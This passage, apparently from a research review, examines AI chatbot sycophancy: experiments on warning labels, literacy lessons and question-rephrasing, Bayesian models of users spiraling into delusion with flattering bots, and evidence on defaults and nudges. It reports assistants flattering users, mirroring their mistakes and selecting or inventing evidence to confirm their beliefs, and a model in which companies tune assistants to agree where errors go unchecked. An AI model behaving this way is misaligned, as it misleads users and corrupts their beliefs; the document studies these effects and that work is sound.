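A lack of detail can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning was just as vague and still worked. A more likely reason is that people who resist a flattering chatbot have to consider that they were wrong, while people who resist one that argues against them can keep their opinion. The subject matter may also matter, since a quarrel with a partner is more personal than housing policy. But according to a one-sentence summary by Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic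 AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. If warnings had succeeded because the subject was political, those labels should have helped.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result counts somewhat against this explanation. They found no sign that their disclosure's effect depended on how much people already supported the policy, even though supporters were hearing arguments they would have welcomed. A direct test would give the same warning to people whose chatbot agrees with them and people whose chatbot opposes them.

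Disclosing the chatbot's instructions would also be harder to use against ordinary sycophancy. The operator of a campaign's chatbot could be made to publish its instructions to persuade. An ordinary assistant usually has no instruction to flatter, because the tendency comes from its training, so a company could only describe the tendency, as the banner did.

### Reaching a better conclusion

Users who discount an assistant's answer still have to find a better one. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school-leavers eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Half of the solutions were wrong. First, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while the others read only a brief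 introduction.

Students who read the longer text accepted wrong solutions 49 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They ignored correct solutions 37 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent, and this difference was statistically significant (d = 0.78). Over four wrong and four right solutions, the average student who read the longer text accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong solutions and ignored about 0.7 more correct ones. Students in both groups also struggled without ChatGPT. They rejected its wrong solutions 69 times in all, but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases.

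The experiment had too few students to reliably detect anything but a large benefit, and it tested wrong answers in general rather than flattery. Other studies have had mixed results. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, its researchers Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that people tended to perform worse when urged to distrust an AI's advice on classifying images. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier studies, by Chiang and Yin (2021) and by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which short texts reduced reliance on bad AI advice. Those studies used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently.

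In their persuasion experiments, Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also made people resist accurate and useful arguments. They call for research on making people more discerning rather than more skeptical of everything.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson specifically about sycophancy. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots completed four survival exercises, in which they ranked items by usefulness, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking. Halfway through, everyone watched a short video that explained what AI can and can't do and mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave one group five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other group learned five strategies against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism and requesting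 evidence.

In the exercises, GPT-4o sometimes repeated users' mistakes in its advice. People's first rankings contained about two items that experts would have left out, and the more of these a ranking had, the more unsuitable items GPT-4o recommended. When it repeated more of a person's mistakes, their final ranking was worse. After the lesson on sycophancy, the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in the same position the user had fell to about a quarter of what the comparison group's results would have predicted. But it repeated people's wrong items about as often as before, and their final rankings were no more accurate.

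The lesson seems to have changed how people used the assistant more than the labels did, but neither group's final rankings improved significantly after the videos. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment compares two lessons and can't show what the basic explanation achieved on its own. The assistant had also mirrored more errors at the start for the group that learned the special strategies, so some of the later drop in mirroring may be a return to normal.

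Longer practice may help more. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem and left important information out of half the prompts.

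Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted these poor prompts 52 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final answers scored modestly higher. These gains are larger than any from the labels, and they involve a skill that pupils could use with any assistant.

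Classes were assigned to the workshop by the school timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also say that neither the workshop nor the test covered recognising sycophancy. A pupil who has learned to question a vague answer about science may not question a reply that praises their essay. A longer course on flattery, with a test some months later, would be a much fairer trial of user literacy than a banner or a four-minute text.

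### Labels and a different model compared

Ibrahim and colleagues measured feeling in the right and willingness to repair in the same way as Cheng and colleagues, who had changed the assistant itself. In Cheng and colleagues' study, an affirming assistant raised feeling in the right by 1.04 points and lowered willingness to repair by 0.49 points compared with a critical one. If we assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points to convert the label results to the same scale, the strongest label lowered feeling in the right by about 0.14 points, and by 0.3 at the favourable end of its confidence interval. The best result for willingness to repair was an increase of about 0.09 points.

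Changing the model appears to have several times the effect of adding a label, but this comparison is between two separate trials with different participants. It also favours changing the model, because the earlier experiment replaced approval with criticism, while a label can at most remove the influence of flattery. If flattery raises people's sense of being in the right by only 0.3 points compared with a neutral reply, as in the earlier worked example, a perfect label could lower it by at most 0.3 points, and the estimated reduction of 0.14 would be nearly half of that. Ibrahim and colleagues had no group with a neutral assistant, so their trial can't show how much influence a label could have removed. A trial that randomly assigned people to a flattering assistant, the same assistant with a label, or a neutral one would show how much of flattery's influence a label removes.

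A better-behaved model may not change what people conclude, either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the ordinary assistant stayed accurate 60 per cent of the time when a simulated user pressed it to accept a wrong answer, compared with 82 per cent for the assistant with the objective persona. But the assistant's manner had no detectable effect on how often people changed their opinions in a study of 200 who discussed topics such as a four-day working week. It also had no detectable effect on the quality of the final emails in a study of another 198 who asked for feedback on them. With only about 50 people for each version, the studies could have missed moderate effects. The discussion topics were also contested, so changing one's mind wasn't necessarily an improvement.

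### Asking instead of telling

Users can also learn to ask for advice in ways that draw less flattery. For *Ask don't tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then reworded each one as statements expressing the same idea. They gave both forms to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had other AI models grade the replies.

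In AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, questions drew almost no sycophancy. Statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale, according to the institute's summary. The models were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. "I believe" also drew more than "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues found that telling the assistant not to flatter was less effective than having it turn the user's statement into a question before answering. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that an instruction against sycophancy reduced it moderately and could backfire. Telling six models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. Stanford (2026) reports that Cheng's team made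 a model more critical by telling it to begin its reply with "wait a minute".

Asking a question instead of stating a view is a boost in the strict sense. It is easy to learn, requires no change of settings, and changes the reply itself, so users don't have to guess how much of the reply to discount. But they have to remember to do it, and users who are already convinced, who attract the most flattery, are the least likely to ask instead of assert. A question can also contain the user's assumptions, as in "Was I right to leave after he humiliated me?" No one has yet tested whether people who learn the technique keep using it or make better decisions. The closest evidence is Koyuturk and colleagues' lesson, which taught people to remove their assumptions from prompts but didn't make their final rankings more accurate.

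Developers can build the same technique into the assistant by adding a system prompt instruction that tells the model to rephrase the user's message as a question before answering. They can also have a second model do the rewriting, so that the answering model sees only the question. This version reduced sycophancy the most. If a user writes "I'm convinced my sister owes me an apology", the answering model would receive something like "Does my sister owe me an apology?" Neither version requires the user to know about sycophancy. AISI cautions that its tests used single, artificial messages on matters with no factually correct answer, so the technique still needs testing in longer conversations with real users, some of whom may reasonably want support more than a verdict.

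## Whether a perfectly informed user would be safe

Short warnings did little for people who talked to a flattering assistant about their own quarrels. A mathematical model can show how far information would protect someone who always used it correctly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, motivated by real cases. In one, Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe within weeks of using a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. Transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, yet his delusion continued.

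### How the simulated conversation works

The user in the model is unsure about one fact, H, which is either 1 or 0. In the paper's example, H = 1 means vaccines are safe and H = 0 means they are dangerous. The true value is always 1, but the user starts by giving each value a probability of 50 per cent.

Evidence arrives as data, which can be pictured as the day's headlines. Each headline supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5, so honest evidence is noisy but points the right way on average. If H were 0, these probabilities would be reversed. The user and the bot both know this, and neither knows H. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

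1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two new headlines.
3. The bot reports one headline. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whichever report would most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
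4. The user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A fabricating bot can invent a headline to flatter the user. A strictly factual bot has to report one of the two headlines it drew, so it can flatter only if at least one of them suits the user. Both bots will support the truth as readily as the falsehood, depending on which one the user voices.

A naive user assumes every reply is impartial. An informed user knows exactly how the bot works except for the value of π. She starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns about π and H together during the conversation. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π.

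| User and bot | How often users reached 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|
| Naive user, fabricating bot | Almost never at π = 0, significantly more often from π = 0.1, and in half of conversations at π = 1 |
| Naive user, factual bot | Less often, but still increasing with π and significantly above the impartial bot from π = 0.1 |
| Informed user, fabricating bot | Far less often, and significantly above the impartial bot only for π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
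| Informed user, factual bot | Less often than naive users, but increasing with π and significantly above the impartial bot from π = 0.2 |

The difference between naive and informed users is large. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the published charts use a scale of up to 60 per cent for naive users but only 1.5 per cent for informed ones.

When the team tested a bot that made up headlines at random, without flattery, naive users still fell into spirals, but at every value of π above zero they did so less often than with the sycophantic bot. Random headlines don't depend on what the user has just said, so they don't build on her earlier mistakes.

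It is more surprising that the factual bot misleads people, because a user sees a great deal of true information over 100 rounds. Only 40 per cent of all headlines support the falsehood, but two drawn at random include at least one that does 64 per cent of the time. If a naive user voices the falsehood, a factual bot with π = 0.5 therefore gives her a headline supporting it in 52 per cent of rounds. When π is above about 0.42, she sees more support for the falsehood than for the truth as long as she keeps voicing it. For a fabricating bot, the threshold is about 0.17.

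Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50 to 70 per cent for leading models, based on the rebuttal tests in SycEval. Batista and Griffiths report that models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of SycEval's cases, so the estimate is a loose guide to how often a real assistant would pick misleading evidence to please someone.

### What a reply is worth

The user's beliefs are easiest to follow as odds, the probability of the falsehood divided by the probability of the truth. She starts at 1 to 1, and the threshold of 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood is 99 to 1. A headline supporting the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true (3/5 against 2/5), so a naive user multiplies her odds by 1.5 when she hears one and divides them by 1.5 when she hears a headline supporting the truth. After eleven more headlines for the falsehood than for the truth,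 her odds are about 86 to 1. After twelve more, they are about 130 to 1, which is past the threshold.

If she keeps stating the falsehood to a fabricating bot with π = 0.5, the bot agrees with her 70 per cent of the time. She gains an average of 0.4 net confirmations per round, so she needs about 30 rounds to cross the threshold.

Now suppose she knows that π is 0.5. When she voices the falsehood, the bot flatters her half the time, whatever the truth is, and reports a real headline the other half. She would hear a confirming reply with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the falsehood were true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it were not. A confirming reply multiplies her odds on the falsehood by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. A contradicting reply still divides them by the full 1.5, because it can only come from a real headline.

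A user who knows that π is 0.5 would need 35 confirming replies in a row to pass odds of 99 to 1, and each contradiction would cancel about three of them. A user who starts out unsure of π gives the first reply the same weight, since her average estimate of π is also 0.5. If the bot then keeps agreeing with her whatever she says, her estimate of π rises and further agreement counts for less. This is why spirals became rarer again once π reached 0.6.

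Replies from a factual bot are harder to dismiss. If the user knows that π is 0.5, each confirming reply multiplies her odds by 0.72/0.52, or about 1.38, and 15 in a row are enough to cross the threshold. Chandra and colleagues suggest that informed users fell into more spirals with factual bots because selective truths make sycophancy harder to detect. Based on the arithmetic above, another reason may be that even a user who already knows π rightly gives a factual bot's replies more weight, so an unlucky run of them shifts her odds further.

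### A limit on the informed user's risk

Probability theory limits how often a correctly informed user can go wrong. If her beliefs about the bot are correct, her odds on the falsehood are a martingale, meaning that their expected next value always equals their present value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is also a martingale.

The example with π = 0.5 shows why. Since vaccines are in fact safe, a user who voices the falsehood hears agreement with probability 0.7 and multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.7. She hears a contradiction with probability 0.3 and multiplies them by 0.2/0.3. The average multiplier is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a short proof that the same cancellation occurs with any source. Each reply's multiplier is its probability under the falsehood divided by its probability under the truth. Weighting each multiplier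 by the reply's probability under the truth cancels the denominator, and the remaining probabilities add up to one. A naive user applies the wrong multipliers, so the terms don't cancel. Her average multiplier in the same situation is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.67, or 1.25, so her odds on the falsehood grow on average by a quarter each time she voices it.

A martingale that starts at 1 and can't go below zero reaches c with probability at most 1/c. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) traces this result to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it in gambling terms, someone making fair bets without credit has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money. If the chance were higher, they could stop once they had doubled it and profit on average, so the bets would not be fair. By the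 same reasoning, a user who starts from even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the falsehood, however long she talks.

An honest bot (π = 0) carries nearly the same risk. With such a bot, the chance of ever hearing twelve more misleading headlines than accurate ones is 0.77 per cent. For a user who knows π exactly, sycophancy can therefore add no more than about a quarter of a percentage point in this model. Nearly all her remaining risk comes from bad luck with noisy evidence.

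The ceiling rises in proportion to the user's starting odds, so it is much less reassuring for someone who already leans towards the falsehood. A user who starts out 90 per cent sure of it has odds of 9 to 1, and her chance of becoming 99 per cent sure can be as high as 9 per cent. People may also act on a belief long before they are 99 per cent sure. For a user who starts at even odds, the ceiling on the chance of reaching 90 per cent confidence is about 11 per cent, although honest headlines alone would take about 9 per cent of users that far at some point.

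The guarantee is weaker when π is uncertain, as it was for the simulated informed users. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish guarantees that hold for every value of an unknown quantity from those that hold only on average over a prior, the probabilities assigned to those values in advance. Here the limit of 1/99 applies only to the average over the user's prior for π, so the rate can exceed 1 per cent at some values if it is lower at others. But values from 0.1 to 0.5 make up 40 per cent of her prior, so the average rate among them can't exceed 1/99 divided by 0.4, or about 2.5 per cent.

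Full information thus removes most of the danger in the model, but not all. The simulated users who were deluded half the time, the "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title, reasoned perfectly but from a false belief about the bot. Chandra and colleagues are right that an awareness campaign would not eliminate spirals, but their simulations suggest it could be highly effective if it gave people an accurate picture of the bot.

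An informed user can still avoid delusion without learning the truth. When π was high, informed users recognised that the bot was unreliable and stayed close to 50 per cent. Even when the user knows that π is 0.5, a fabricating bot moves her towards the truth only about a third as fast as an impartial one, and no warning can recover a headline that the bot replaced with an invention. With the same knowledge of π, she learns about as quickly from a factual bot as from an impartial one, because she can also draw conclusions when it fails to find anything that supports her.

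### Users who expect the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more hopeful model to explain why a sycophantic assistant brought people's decisions closer together in their experiment. Two users start with different estimates of some quantity. The assistant has an estimate of its own, s, and sends each user the message s + βd, where d is +1 for someone leaning high and −1 for someone leaning low, and β is the size of the slant. Users don't know β exactly, but they know its average, β̄, and subtract it before combining the advice with their own view. The gap between the two users' estimates then changes by

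w[2(β − β̄) − Δμ],

where Δμ is the initial gap and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight users give to the advice.

Suppose one person guesses that a tax bill is $8,000 and another guesses $12,000. The assistant estimates $10,000, but to please them it tells the first person $9,000 and the second $11,000. Both expect this $1,000 adjustment, so they work out that the estimate is $10,000 and move halfway towards it. Their new guesses are $9,000 and $11,000, which halves the gap between them. The result would be the same if the adjustment were $3,000 and they expected that. If they instead took the answers of $9,000 and $11,000 at face value, they would end at $8,500 and $11,500. If the assistant adjusted its answers by $3,000 while they expected $1,000, they would keep their original guesses.

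The experiment supports part of this account. An unusually sycophantic assistant brought people together much less than an ordinary one, as the formula predicts when β exceeds β̄. People who used AI at least weekly have had more chance to learn how much it flatters. They converged by 0.29 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary assistant, compared with 0.07 for less frequent users. But if inexperience makes people expect too little slant, the formula predicts a similar difference with the more sycophantic assistant. The figures there were 0.04 and 0.01, so experience seemed to make no difference. The estimates are imprecise, and frequent users may also give advice more weight, but the evidence for discounting remains indirect.

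The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they describe sycophancy differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant shifts its answer away from its private estimate, but a higher estimate still produces a higher answer, so a user who knows the shift can undo it. Chandra and colleagues' fabricating bot gives the same answer whatever the evidence shows. Batista and Griffiths' assistant similarly always gave examples that fitted the user's guess, so a user who knew this would ignore them and learn nothing.

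Real assistants probably both shift their answers to please users and give answers that carry no information. An assistant that rounds up a valuation for a hopeful seller is shifting its answer, and a seller who knew the size of the shift could correct for it. If an assistant tells both parties to a quarrel that they were in the right, neither can work out from its answer who was.

### What real users may lack

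Both models assume that people know how the assistant produces its answers. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the informed user knows the full procedure and has only one number to learn, while in Conlon and Schwardmann's, the user knows how slanted the answers are on average. Real users have to infer this from experience, often without finding out later whether the advice was right. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites work showing that people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning come to overtrust like-minded sources, even if that reasoning is only slightly biased. Such people would overestimate the expertise of an assistant that flatters them.

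The models also assume that users calculate how much each reply should change their beliefs. The informed user revises two beliefs after every reply, remembers everything she has learned about the bot and has no wish to be proved right. When she trusts the bot less, the same calculation makes its replies sway her less, whereas the warning labels lowered people's trust without clearly changing their judgement.

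Chandra and colleagues go too far in calling their ideal user a "theoretical upper bound" on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, because someone who ignores chatbots can't be deluded by them, though they can't learn from them either. Real people may partly ignore chatbots too. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations of unknown reliability, participants changed their beliefs more when a recommendation contradicted those beliefs more strongly. Recommendations that sufficiently confirmed what they already thought seemed to have no effect. This resembles the informed user's tendency to give contradictions more weight, and it would make spirals less likely. But in Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people did grow more confident when the assistant's examples fitted their guesses, so this protection can't be universal.

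Some simplifications make the simulated conversation more dangerous than a real one. The user has no source of information except the bot, whereas a real person can ask a doctor or a friend. Others make it safer. The bot draws new headlines every round, but a real assistant can restate one point many times, and a user who counts each version as new evidence will become overconfident even if she allows for flattery. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* adds that the work leaves open how often spirals happen with real people and today's chatbots. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible settings rather than fitting them to data, so their rates can be used to compare conditions but not to predict how many people will be harmed.

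### What a warning would have to convey

In both models, a useful warning states how much an assistant flatters, and ideally on which subjects. "This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong" helps a naive user by telling her that π is not zero, but not whether to give a confirming reply most of its apparent weight or almost none. A confirming reply is worth a factor of 1.39 at π = 0.1, close to its apparent weight, but only 1.02 at π = 0.9.

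In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a warning can also make users overcorrect. If the two people estimating the tax bill expected a slant of $2,000 when it was really $1,000, the high guesser would hear $11,000, read it as $9,000 and settle on $10,500. The low guesser would settle on $9,500. They would end up closer together than the evidence justified. The same would happen if a company removed the slant without telling users who had learned to expect it.

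On this account, making an assistant less agreeable helps naive users but has no lasting benefit for those who already discount its advice correctly. They would gain more from an assistant with a predictable slant. Users give the advice a lower weight w when they are less certain of the slant β, because they can't tell how much to subtract. If a user's own uncertainty and the assistant's error have equal variance, she gives the advice a weight of one half when she knows the slant exactly. If her uncertainty about the slant also has that variance, the weight drops to a third. Users therefore learn less from an assistant whose flattery varies widely from day to day than from one that always flatters by the same amount.

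Chandra and colleagues' model gives a stronger reason to change the assistant itself. Lowering π protects naive users, who face most of the danger, and gives informed users real evidence instead of inventions they would have to ignore. Chandra and colleagues recommend tackling sycophancy directly and warn against treating spirals as a sign of lazy or irrational thinking.

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable on the user's subject as it is on the subjects the company advertises. The user knows how the company has set the assistant to report its estimates, but not how reliable it is on her subject. If she checks all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating how far the assistant's estimates differ from her existing view, because a well-informed source would differ more from that view. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently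 more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards her view, where she is less likely to catch a mistake. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy. The result assumes that the company tunes its assistant purely for reputation, but it suggests that telling people to double-check whatever surprises them could give companies a reason to make assistants agree with users. Telling people to also check some of the answers they like would weaken that incentive.

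## How defaults work and how large their effects are

A default affects even people who never read a warning or consider how much to trust an answer. Most of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from pensions and organ donation, where people can opt out, so it applies to settings that users can change rather than to retraining the model.

### Why people stay with a default

People may keep a default because switching takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because giving up what they already have feels like a loss. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls these channels ease, endorsement and endowment. They often operate together, so the most useful experiments change only one.

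Defaults can have a large effect even when changing them takes almost no effort. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. In one version, residents were organ donors only if they signed up, and in another they were donors unless they objected. Participants could change their status with a single click. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82 per cent chose to be donors when that was the default, 42 per cent when the default was not to be a donor, and 79 per cent when there was no default. A click is too little effort to explain the 40-point gap between the two defaults, though the choice was hypothetical and people might take more trouble over a real one.

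The effort an action takes affects whether people do it. In the experiments combined in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, making an action easier or harder had an average effect of d = 0.52, the largest of the six kinds of intervention compared. Governments sometimes make opting out harder to keep people in the default. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

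Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice. Distrust would make no difference if people kept defaults only to save themselves trouble, so the result suggests that the others were partly treating the default as advice.

Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) tested whether people favour the status quo by arbitrarily labelling one policy option as the existing one. The label made that option more attractive, even though it did not make the alternative harder to choose. The experiment may still not fully isolate the feeling of loss, since people could assume there was a good reason for adopting the existing policy.

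### Who switches and who stays

In the simplest model, a person switches only if the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose an employee would ideally save x per cent of pay, the default is D per cent, and being away from the ideal costs the employee k(x − D)² dollars. If switching costs c dollars, the employee switches when

k(x − D)² > c,

and otherwise stays. Everyone whose ideal lies within √(c/k) percentage points of the default therefore keeps it.

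With c = $250 and an invented value of k = $10, that distance is 5 percentage points. If the default is 3 per cent, everyone whose ideal is 8 per cent or less keeps it, including people who would rather save nothing. If the default is 12 per cent, only people whose ideal is between 7 and 17 per cent keep it. Someone who wants to save 6 per cent would keep the lower default but opt out of the higher one.

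The $250 comes from a model of American pension saving by Choukhmane (2024). In the model, this modest cost helps to explain why new employees who have to sign up put it off, and why those already enrolled don't opt out. Those who put it off do so partly because they can't yet keep all of their employer's contributions if they leave the job.

The other two channels fit into the same framework. A recommendation changes what people think their ideal is. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, changes how they add up the consequences of switching. Suppose switching gains a person one benefit worth $100 and loses them another worth $60. Switching is then worth up to $40 of effort. If losses count double, the $60 loss feels like $120, and the person stays even when switching takes no effort.

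People who keep a default only because switching takes effort believe that the benefit would not be worth the effort, but they can be wrong. For example, a user who has never noticed an assistant's flattery sees no reason to choose a candid setting.

### Automatic enrolment in pensions

The classic field study, *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), examined a change to the 401(k) at a large American health care and insurance company. A 401(k) is a workplace account into which employees pay part of their salary for retirement. Employees who joined the company before April 1998 had to sign up to take part. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically, at 3 per cent of pay in a low-risk fund, and let them leave or change the amount at any time. Three to 15 months after joining, 86 per cent of those enrolled automatically were in the scheme, compared with 37 per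 cent, at the same stage, of people who had joined in the year before the change.

Participation also became more equal. The gap between the pay groups with the highest and lowest participation shrank from 55 percentage points to 15, and the gap between white and black employees shrank from over 20 points to 7.

Madrian and Shea compared automatic enrolment with financial education. Two earlier studies had found participation rates about 8 and 12 percentage points higher at employers that offered education such as seminars and newsletters. Madrian and Shea estimated that automatic enrolment would eventually raise participation across the whole company by 25 points, from 61 to 86 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the estimate assumes that future employees will behave like the first automatically enrolled group, and the education figures come from other employers. Still, it is one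 of the few comparisons researchers have made between a default and an attempt to teach people about the same decision.

The default had a less welcome effect on how much people saved. Of the automatically enrolled participants, 76 per cent paid in exactly 3 per cent of their salary. Among participants who had to sign up for themselves, only 11 per cent chose that rate and 30 per cent chose 6 per cent. Some people who would have joined anyway evidently paid in less because of the new default. Madrian and Shea put this down partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as the company's advice.

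Average contributions among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay. Although participation more than doubled, average saving among all new employees rose only from about 2.7 to 3.8 per cent of pay, counting non-participants as saving nothing. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) points to a warning in the published version of the paper, where simulations suggested that automatic enrolment might reduce total savings within a few years, compared with a scheme that made people decide for themselves.

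Later work has reduced the estimated benefit further. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. When they extrapolated from the first year and assumed, as earlier research suggested, that 85 per cent of people would accept the yearly increases, they estimated that saving rose by an average of 2.6 per cent of income. Their most complete estimate was 0.6 per cent.

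Most of the difference comes from what people did later. Employees who had to sign up gradually caught up with those the firm had enrolled. Across 21 firms with automatic increases, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase, and 29 per cent accepted the third. Many people left before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts.

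Nine firms are a small sample. The estimate also assumes that people who change jobs move to a firm with the same scheme and behave as they did before. When Choi and colleagues instead used the higher acceptance rates reported by Vanguard, a large pension administrator, the estimated benefit of combining enrolment with yearly increases rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of income, still well below the early projections.

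Some of this erosion is specific to pensions, because people can withdraw savings but can't undo the effect of a reply they have already read. Catching up by people without the default is a more general problem, since the first-day difference between two groups overstates a default's effect if those people would have made the same choice a year later.

### Consent and actual organ donation

Johnson and Goldstein also compared organ donation consent rates in European countries. In four countries where people had to sign up as donors, an average of about 15 per cent had done so. In seven that presumed consent unless people objected, an average of about 98 per cent counted as consenting. Persuasion achieved little by comparison in the Netherlands, which required people to sign up. The country ran an educational campaign in 1998 and sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register,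 in a population of 15.8 million, but its consent rate did not change.

In a country with presumed consent, the chart's figure includes everyone who has not formally objected, even people who have never heard of the register. Readers often mistake it for the share of people who want to donate. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing it as the share of people "willing to donate their organs after they pass away". In most countries families can also refuse, whatever the register shows.

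Actual donations differed much less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or by 16 per cent. Another team, whose data covered more of Eastern Europe, estimated a rise from 10.8 to 16.9, or 56 per cent. Both estimates compare countries that differ in many ways, so other differences may explain part of the increase. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, concludes that presumed consent is one influence among many and stresses investment in transplant hospitals and staff.

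The default had a very large effect on whether people were recorded as donors, but a much smaller one on actual donations, which also depended on relatives and surgeons. In the online experiment, people who had to choose without a default agreed to donate at almost the same rate as those whose default was to donate, so presumed consent may have worked partly by sparing willing donors the trouble of signing up.

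### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between a default of taking part and a default of not taking part, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68. Where people either accepted or declined an option, making it the default raised acceptance by an average of 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

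Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than in other areas, and less well for environmental decisions. To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each default seemed to act through each of the three channels: recommendation, status quo and ease. Defaults that looked more like recommendations, or more like the status quo, had larger effects. The rating for ease did not predict the size of the effect, but few of the studies varied the effort of switching very much, so this is weak evidence that effort is unimportant.

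Averages like these can be too high because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They advise caution about this result because one of their tests is unreliable when effects vary as much between studies as they did here.

The dispute over publication bias is about nudges in general. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The first version gave 0.62 for defaults alone. Two replies in the same journal adjusted for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models. Some estimate how much more often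 journals publish successful results, and others estimate how much effects shrink as studies become more precise. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disagrees with both replies and estimates the average effect among positive results only. The table compares these analyses.

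| Analysis | What it covers | Average d before correction | Average d after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that provide information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
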